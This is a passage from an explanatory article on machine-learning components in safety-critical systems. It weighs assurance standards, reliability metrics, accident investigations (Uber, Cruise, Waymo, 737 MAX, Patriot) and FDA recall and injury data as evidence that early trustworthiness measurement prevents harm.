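# Machine-learning components in safety-critical avionics, mobility, healthcare and defence systems, and the risks of deploying them without early measures of trustworthiness

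## Machine-learning components and the case for measuring them early

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage, such as aircraft controls, car brakes, patient monitoring or weapons. Engineers now build some parts of these systems, called ML components, with machine learning (ML), in which a computer fits a model to data to do a job for which nobody has written explicit rules. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) warned that deploying an ML component in avionics, mobility, healthcare or defence becomes risky unless its trustworthiness is assessed from the early stages of development. The group worked within Confiance.ai, a French state-backed programme of companies and research centres.

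The warning is the paper's first sentence. It has no citation behind it, and the paper then turns to a different job, a method for combining many scores into one. So the support has to come from elsewhere. The claim splits into three parts that evidence can test:

- Failures of these components can have severe consequences.
- Assessment should begin early in development.
- Measurement before failure can guide correction and redesign.

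The paper never quite states that measurement guides redesign, but early assessment would have little point otherwise. An earlier Confiance.ai paper, *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022), does describe such a loop, in which developers test a model and then either deploy it or go back to training, depending on the result.

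Any of the three claims could be false while the others are true. A component might fail often but do little harm because the rest of the system catches its errors. A thorough test in the last month might find everything that two years of earlier measurement would have found. Or a team might measure diligently, get good results and still release a component that fails, because it measured the wrong thing.

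### Where the component sits

Whether a component is safety-critical depends on what it is used for. Errors by a network that finds faces in holiday photographs are harmless, but a similar network could injure someone if a braking system relied on it to detect pedestrians. Aviation regulators grade the possible consequences of failure from minor to catastrophic, and for large transport aircraft they aim for no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours.

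Data usually passes from a sensor through the model to decision logic, and then to an actuator or a person. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studies an example in which a camera photographs the runway from several kilometres away and a neural network estimates where the runway's corners lie in the image. Conventional geometry then converts those points into a camera position that a landing system can use. At that distance the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach.

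Who acts on the output matters as much. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used this distinction to sort applications into three levels in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action, with help from the system. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, while a person keeps full oversight and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or plays no part. EASA also said it would at first exclude machine learning from the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft, because it had too little experience with the methods.

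Each of the four sectors offers a real example:

- In avionics, the Swiss company Daedalean developed a neural network that detects birds, helicopters and other hazards in camera images to assist a single pilot, as Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported.
- In mobility, driving systems detect pedestrians in the vehicle's path.
- In healthcare, a model from the American records company Epic scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.
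- In defence, the US military's Project Maven, begun in 2017, applies image recognition to drone video to pick out vehicles and other objects.

A pedestrian detector may trigger the brakes directly. The other components mainly inform a pilot, a clinician or an analyst, who may catch an error or act on it. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because operators can trust a system's outputs too much or too little.

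### Why ordinary assurance falls short

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For conventional flight software, this work follows the standard DO-178C. Engineers write requirements, refine them into a detailed design, write code to match, and keep links that let a reviewer trace requirements to code and code back to requirements. Testing supplements this process but does not replace it, because testing alone cannot show that no errors remain.

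An ML component breaks the chain near the top, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every light, coat and posture. Developers supply examples instead, and the examples become part of the specification. Mattioli and colleagues accepted in 2022 that the training data could count as detailed requirements for the component. A gap in the data is then a gap in the requirements, and a reviewer will not find it by reading a document. Some errors are hard to find even in the data. EASA gives the example of a Fahrenheit temperature entered in a Celsius column, where the number still falls within the permitted range.

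Machine learning also breaks the link from requirement to code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that the "source code" of a neural network is its training process and its weights (the numbers that training sets), and that the requirements document specifies neither. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know which of them implement "detect a child behind a parked car". The paper's other objection, that neural networks are not deterministic, is less convincing. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, and a frozen network ordinarily gives the same output for the same input. The uncertainty is whether training produced the behaviour that the engineers asked for.

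Testing therefore has to provide more of the assurance, though it is poorly suited to this. Results on a finite test set may be weak evidence of how a model handles inputs the set does not cover. Valentin and colleagues add that test data alone cannot readily show whether a model has learned a general method or relies on coincidences in the data, such as a haze or colour tone that happens to occur with certain runways. Developers usually hold back part of the collected data for a final test, but this part tends to have the same gaps as the rest because it comes from the same collection. The 2022 Confiance.ai paper notes that this kind of test has few links to the operating constraints in the specification, and that a valid demonstration might need millions of samples in the worst case.

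Developers respond by specifying the conditions in which a component should work, such as particular roads, weather or patient groups. This set of conditions, called the operational design domain, guides data collection and gives operators limits to monitor. But people have to choose which conditions to list, and they can miss one that matters. EASA calls an input a "novelty" if it meets every listed condition but belongs outside the domain because of such an omission.

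Worse, the component may give no sign that anything is wrong. A classifier that receives an image unlike anything in its training data still returns a label, sometimes with a high confidence score. Running several models side by side helps, since disagreement between them is a warning. But Valentin and colleagues point out that a model can fail to pick up the features it needs even when the input lies well inside the operational design domain and the models agree. To address this, they built a runtime monitor, a separate check on the component in operation, that examines the network's internal features and can flag a prediction for rejection.

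*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that conventional hardware and software have long misbehaved in ways that looked like magic, and that the belief that ML is unique has led developers to abandon requirements engineering on a wide scale. This criticism seems fair, because a team can write down the intended function, the operating conditions and the demands on the data before it trains anything. The team still cannot trace a requirement to the model's weights, but it has one less excuse for starting late.

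The order of work is also a problem, because aviation's procedures move from one document and approval gate to the next, while ML developers train, test, change the data and train again. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this mismatch and cites a literature review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification), runtime monitoring and restrictions on the system's architecture each met only some of the objectives. A common standard might settle which combination to use. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing one for ML in aviation, but according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), it was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for the end of December.

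EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions with developers, partly to avoid late surprises in certification. A team that collected its images in the wrong weather, for example, would rather find out before using them to build the model, the monitor and the safety case (the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting). This reasoning supports measuring early, but it doesn't show that early measurement has produced better designs.

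### Trust, failure and harm

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Mattioli and colleagues (2023) adopted a definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Trust does not always match trustworthiness. For example, a pilot may ignore a good warning system, or a doctor may rely on a poor one. Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure trustworthiness like a physical quantity. People can instead assess its attributes, which are single properties such as accuracy, robustness or explainability. They do this with metrics, which are defined procedures for giving an attribute a value.

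Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that scholars apply "trustworthiness" both to a property of a system and to people's perception of it. Their review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences found that research often favours technical precision over social and ethical considerations. This is a practical problem for early measurement, because a developer can score a model's accuracy long before release but cannot tell from that score whether a nurse who has dismissed forty alarms in a shift will act on the next one.

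Component failures also differ from system accidents. A component fails when it can no longer function as intended. A system accident is harm caused by how the whole system works, and it can occur even when every component meets its specification. For example, a detector may identify a pedestrian within its required time, but the car still hits the pedestrian because the braking software, also as required, waits another second for confirmation. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes the general point that checking a component against its specification does not establish what happens when components interact. It is also common for a component to fail without causing an accident, as when the detector misses a pedestrian but the driver brakes in time. Whether an accident occurred is therefore not, by itself, evidence of whether the ML component worked.

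An early measure is any measurement made before people rely on the component, from the first requirements to the last test before use. Accident reports, recalls and injury records are not early measures, because they come after harm or after a defect is found in use. The definition covers more than the measures recommended in the 2023 claim. If a final test would have caught a fatal defect, that is a good reason to test before release, but it does not show that the team needed to start measuring at the design stage.

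### Reading the numbers

Studies of models that raise alarms often report sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis, so its positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If only 10 patients have sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity produces 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value drops to about 7%.

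Engineers often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". Even specialists mix them up. The 2023 Confiance.ai paper, for example, says that a precision close to 1 means the model missed no true positives, which describes recall.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The landing-system monitor of Valentin and colleagues reached 0.96 on an artificial dataset, so it ranked such pairs correctly about 96 times in 100. A hospital or an airline cannot tell from the AUROC where to set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms will follow.

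### Evidence that may not agree

Accident investigations show most closely how a component contributed to harm, but they start from the harm and seldom show how often the same component worked. Recall and crash records provide counts, which depend on who has to report what. Repeated validation of a single hospital model shows how well its measured performance holds up at new sites. Statistical theory shows the limits of what any feasible amount of testing can reveal about rare failures. Scoring methods, demonstration projects and laboratory experiments address early measurement directly, usually without putting anyone at risk. Staged trials are closer to real use, and some run a model on live data while keeping its outputs hidden. Rules set out what developers must do, and surveys and audits show how much of it they do.

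These sources can disagree without any of them being wrong. An investigator may record a system accident where a test engineer would find no component failure. A model with a good AUROC may overwhelm staff with false alarms at a hospital where the condition is rare. The evidence is also biased in a way no method fully removes, because when early measurement works, developers fix the defect before release and prevent the accident that would have shown the measurement's value.

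## Accident investigations in road transport, aviation and defence

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's logs.

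The car carried cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Software combined their data to detect objects and sort them into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally predicted that an object classed as a vehicle would continue along its lane.

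This design had two weaknesses. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions. The software also had no goal of crossing the road for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. In Tempe it never did so, as the investigators' timeline shows:

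| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
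| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, which was early enough. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

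Uber's emergency logic then took over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard and the operator could act. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. No alarm sounded when the delay began. Once it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without trying to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

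Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have changed little. Under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, 1.2 seconds of braking would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph, to roughly 35 mph. To avoid the crash, the software needed to recognise the danger in the preceding four seconds.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and could have provided further protection, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, engineers changed the radar frequency and set up a priority rule, which allowed the Volvo and Uber systems to run together.

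The other protection was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering. Uber had used two people per car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one. It also filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the eleven months to February 2018, so it knew that inattention was a problem.

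Uber knew about jaywalkers, as its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. It trained operators with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians in the road, but its software had no provision for jaywalkers. Uber had no dedicated safety manager to notice this mismatch. The head of operations covered the role, without experience in safety management.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It concluded that the company had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk from its software's limitations. This supports assessing hazards before road tests, but it is less clear that a better classifier score would have helped. A detector can be right on most images and still classify the same object differently from one moment to the next. This instability was dangerous because Uber's software discarded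 an object's history each time its classification changed. To find the problem, Uber would have had to test the classifier, the path prediction and the brakes together, on a person crossing where there was no crosswalk.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then pulled over with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause.

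Exponent concluded that a Cruise robotaxi could not have predicted that another car would hit a woman, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The robotaxi's sensors detected that collision, and it slowed very slightly before hitting her too. Smart Cities Dive gives the speed at impact as 18.6 mph. The robotaxi then moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

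Exponent traced this second movement to three errors, as summarised in CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and misjudged the car's own position. As a result, the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. Pulling over after a minor scrape makes sense because it clears the lane for other traffic, but it is dangerous when a person may be under the car. Because of the errors, the software lacked the information to tell these situations apart.

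This failure differs from the one in Tempe. Better prediction of the pedestrian's path before the first collision would not have fixed it, and a test that ended at impact would have missed it. Testers could have placed a dummy under or against the car after a simulated collision and checked whether the car stayed still. Both reviews treated Cruise's safety engineering and operating practices as outside their scope, so they explain how the car failed better than why Cruise hadn't found the fault sooner. It is therefore hard to say whether Cruise should have found it with such a test.

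Quinn Emanuel's legal review dealt mostly with what happened after the collision. Cruise had played, or tried to play, video of the dragging in meetings with regulators. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that connection problems kept some regulators from seeing it, and that Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging aloud. The review found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, but it criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators among managers who have since left (Fortune, 2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging.

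Cruise paid for both reviews, so neither was as independent as a federal investigation. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel represented General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not describe General Motors' at all. The account of the technical sequence is probably less vulnerable to this conflict of interest than the judgment about intent, because it had to be consistent with the car's logs.

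### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, began driving on too soon after stopping for school buses. Waymo explained why in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

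Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. It had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path, even though the children might still be crossing. Companies often use learned models for this kind of prediction, but Waymo did not say in the filing whether it had.

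Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. A media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta that same day prompted the regulator to open an investigation in October, as described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. By then Waymo's engineers had noticed such events becoming more frequent, and they identified the cause during October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

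Up to this point, measurement seems to have guided the correction well, although it took place on public roads. The school district in Austin, Texas, was less satisfied. In a letter in NHTSA's investigation file, it counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. Five had occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in these five may not yet have had the correction, because Waymo did not finish updating its fleet until 17 November.

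That explanation does not cover the later cases. By the middle of January, Waymo cars in Austin had illegally passed school buses 24 times, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January cases. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

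The car acted correctly until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, so the mistake was hardly unusual, but Waymo had intended the assistant as a safeguard. The case also shows why correcting the August fault could not be enough. That correction addressed violations in which the car decided by itself that it was blocking the bus, but the January violation followed the assistant's wrong answer.

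In a statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that it had also collected data with the district on the buses' light patterns and the conditions in which they appear, and that performance had improved materially since the software update. Collecting such data does not require an accident or a violation, so the company could have done it before carrying passengers near Austin's schools. The data might not have revealed the August fault, however, because that fault arose after the car had already stopped for the bus.

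The accident investigators added a case from 25 March 2026 to their investigation, Audacy reported. In November 2026 the regulator opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

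These two statements are compatible, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, and the later incidents may have happened mainly in the first few months. The correction may still have had an effect even though most incidents came after it, because the August software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and the period since then is much longer. However, the regulator's finding shows that the recall did not end the violations.

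Waymo's account does not make clear what testing the August release went through before it reached the fleet. An obvious check would have been to simulate a school-bus stop with each new version of the prediction software. Investigators have not yet said whether Waymo ran such a test or, if it did, why the test might have missed the problem.

### Aviation

No published investigation appears to have attributed an accident in a certified aircraft to an ML component. This is weak evidence that such components are safe, because certified aircraft have contained so few of them.

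The Boeing 737 MAX provides a well-documented example of an early hazard assessment that went out of date. Its MCAS flight-control software, which used no machine learning, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

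As originally designed, MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the aircraft needed larger movements, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after reviewing the expanded version.

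The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. US accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor fault. In the accident flights, that fault also set off several other warnings, which the crews had to deal with at the same time. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change to MCAS, and that key engineers at the aviation regulator did not know about it.

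Boeing assessed the hazard early, but decisions about the system still relied on that assessment after the system had become more powerful. The later review relied on an assumption that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. Developers of ML components face this risk whenever they retrain a model or connect it to something new. Waymo's priority-vehicle feature, for example, was harmless until the predictions feeding into it changed.

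### Defence

Military cases are harder to assess because much of the evidence is secret and the best-known accidents did not involve machine learning. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

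The Patriot used programmed rules to classify what its radar detected. A British board of inquiry found that, from the way the Tornado was flying, these rules had identified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself as friendly, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a better picture of the air traffic, and the crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system.

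The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its 2005 review of the Patriot's performance that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. The board was not surprised, because the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, but it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. This case is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with the idea that early measurement prevents accidents, because the military had repeatedly measured the problem in conditions meant to resemble combat and still used the system in war.

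The board also explained why even a very low chance of misidentification each time a radar observed a friendly aircraft could be expected to produce some deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and dozens of Patriot units were in the region, so there were potentially millions of such observations.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on two accidents involving autonomous, uncrewed boats during US Navy tests off California that summer. In one, a software fault left a boat stalled, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel towing it. The support vessel's captain went into the water and was rescued.

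Reuters attributed the problems to a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Its account relied on videos and people familiar with the tests, not an official investigation, and did not trace either accident to a learned model. The accidents are therefore weak evidence about machine learning itself. As in the Tempe case, the trouble arose partly where separate systems had to work together. The accidents happened during tests meant to find such faults before the boats enter service, but a fault still put the captain at risk.

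### Reading an accident backwards

It is usually easier to show that a missing safeguard would have helped than to show the same for a missing measurement. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its disabled braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before impact. Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have braked in time.

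Each of these results has limitations, according to the NTSB report. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Uber ran its simulation with software it had revised after learning exactly how the crash happened. The closed-course test is a useful check on both simulations because it used a real car. Together, the results are good evidence that leaving Volvo's automatic braking switched on would have saved the woman's life, or at least given her a better chance of surviving.

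Showing that an early measure would have done the same takes several more steps. Someone at Uber would have had to choose the right test, run it under the right conditions, recognise the result as serious and persuade the company to change the car. None of these steps happened, so the investigators could not observe them. The Patriot exercises show that the last step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

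Nobody knows how many people crossed in front of Uber's test cars in Tempe without injury, so a rate of harm cannot be calculated from the crash. A list of accidents also cannot show whether companies that measured trustworthiness early had fewer accidents, because that would require comparable information about companies whose cars did not crash.

Hindsight makes a missing check look more obvious than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an outcome judged it more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. An investigator who knows that a woman died while pushing a bicycle across a dark road will find it hard to see that scenario as an engineer would have before the accident, as one of several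 hundred to consider.

Records from before an accident are the best protection against this bias. Uber was already training its operators to watch for jaywalkers before the Tempe crash, so the hazard was foreseeable. The Patriot's identification failures were also on record before the war. There is no comparable record for Cruise because its reviewers did not examine the company's safety engineering, so it would be unfair to assume that the danger of moving off after a collision seemed as obvious beforehand as it does now.

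## Recalls, injury reports and crash rates

Calculating a rate of harm requires counting both the harmful events and the occasions on which they could have happened, such as operations or miles driven. US regulators collect a lot of information about the events, but the number of occasions is often missing. The main exception is a robotaxi company that voluntarily publishes its mileage.

### Recalled medical devices

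The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI. Nearly all of them reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without testing it on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 devices on the list with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. A recall can take a device out of use, but it can also be a software fix or corrected instructions.

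Lee and colleagues found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. This means that recalls came sooner, not that AI devices were recalled twice as often. The difference may also partly reflect how new many of the devices are, since one cleared in 2024 has had no time for a late recall. But the first year does look riskier even when Lee and colleagues use a method that allows for short follow-up. They estimate that about 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year and another 3.1% over the next two years combined.

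They used the FDA's public summaries to sort devices by clinical validation into those with none reported, those the maker had tested on existing patient data, and those the maker had tested in a prospective trial. Their most relevant result for early measurement is that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

The odds of recall are the probability of a recall divided by the probability of no recall. Suppose makers recall 4% of validated devices. The odds are then 4 to 96, or about 0.042. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.8 gives odds of about 0.117, or a probability of about 10%. Because recalls are fairly rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities, so "nearly three times as likely" is a tolerable summary. The confidence interval excludes 1, the value for no association, but it is wide,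 so the size of the association is quite uncertain.

Tinglong Dai, the study's corresponding author, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". Dai also noted that the vast majority of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. This is weak evidence, because the same is true of devices that were not recalled. Among the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, the public summaries mention a randomised trial for 6 and a prospective study of any kind for 53. The odds ratio is better evidence because it compares recalled devices with the rest, but several factors besides testing could have produced it.

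Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Being publicly traded had an odds ratio of 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6), twice that for missing validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, which gives faults more chances to appear, and employ more people to log complaints. The analysis adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for the number of units in use or whether the product was a whole scanner or only software.

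That last distinction matters because many recalls have little to do with a learned model. According to the makers, 109 of the 182 events involved diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 involved delayed or lost functions, and 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards. Even a diagnostic error may have an ordinary cause. The faults in FDA records of recalled AI devices include grease that could leave marks on head scans, a probe handle that could crack, a scanner loud enough to threaten patients' hearing, and software that could show another patient's images. Testing the model on patient data would have caught few of these faults. If such recalls are also more common among devices without reported validation, the most likely reason is that the two groups contain different kinds of product.

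The labels are also uncertain, because a maker may have validated a device without reporting it in the public summary. Among the summaries for the 691 devices, 47% gave no study design, 53% gave no sample size, more than 95% left out patient demographics, and only three reported patient outcomes. With 60 recalled devices in total, relabelling a few could noticeably change the odds ratio.

There is also little evidence that prospective trials led to fewer recalls than tests on existing data. Recalled devices averaged 3.4 recalls each if they had no reported validation, 1.9 if the maker had used existing data and 2.0 if it had run a prospective trial. The last two averages come from small groups, so they don't show that prospective trials are pointless. Lee and colleagues still recommend requiring such trials, or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

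The study is consistent with the idea that measuring before release prevents problems, but differences between companies and products could also explain its results. Clinical validation also tends to come near the end of development, so even a causal link would be weak evidence about the value of measuring at the design stage. A more convincing study would compare similar devices with similar sales and count only the recalls in which the learned model was at fault.

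### Injury reports and the TruDi system

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. By November 2024 it had received 489 reports, all about just 36 of the 691 devices. They covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. A Reuters investigation, which Tuoi Tre News published as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. By then the FDA's list had grown to 1,357 devices. The counts cover different devices and dates, so the increase between them doesn't show a trend. Only 115 of the 1,401 reports mention software, algorithms or programming.

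The investigation's main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the update and November 2025, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for an instrument. According to the reports, cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two more had strokes after injuries to a major artery, and both have sued.

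One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology and ignored a surgeon's warning about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any of the injuries.

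The FDA received fewer than three reports a year before the update and about 25 a year afterwards. If surgeons had also begun using the system nine or ten times as often, the rate per operation would have stayed the same. That would be a lot of growth, so the increase is a good reason to investigate. But the reports do not include the number of operations, so they do not give a rate. People may also have become more willing to report problems once AI was involved or once patients had sued, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

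Even a real rise in the rate would not show that the learned component was responsible. Acclarent says TruDi uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Most of the alleged errors concerned the instrument's location. A tracking fault could have caused these errors while the learned component worked as intended, or the update could have disturbed the tracking. To find the cause, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version, the logs from the operations that went wrong, and the injury rate in similar operations without TruDi.

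Reports can also overstate how often a device failed. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with the data display, but would not explain each incident in full.

On the other hand, the worst errors of some models may never be reported. If an image-reading model misses a tumour, the patient goes home, and a doctor who finds the tumour a year later may have no reason to suspect the software. The reports are therefore a poor measure of the harm that models cause, because they include too many events that the model did not cause and leave out too many of its unnoticed errors.

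### How US regulators count robotaxi crashes

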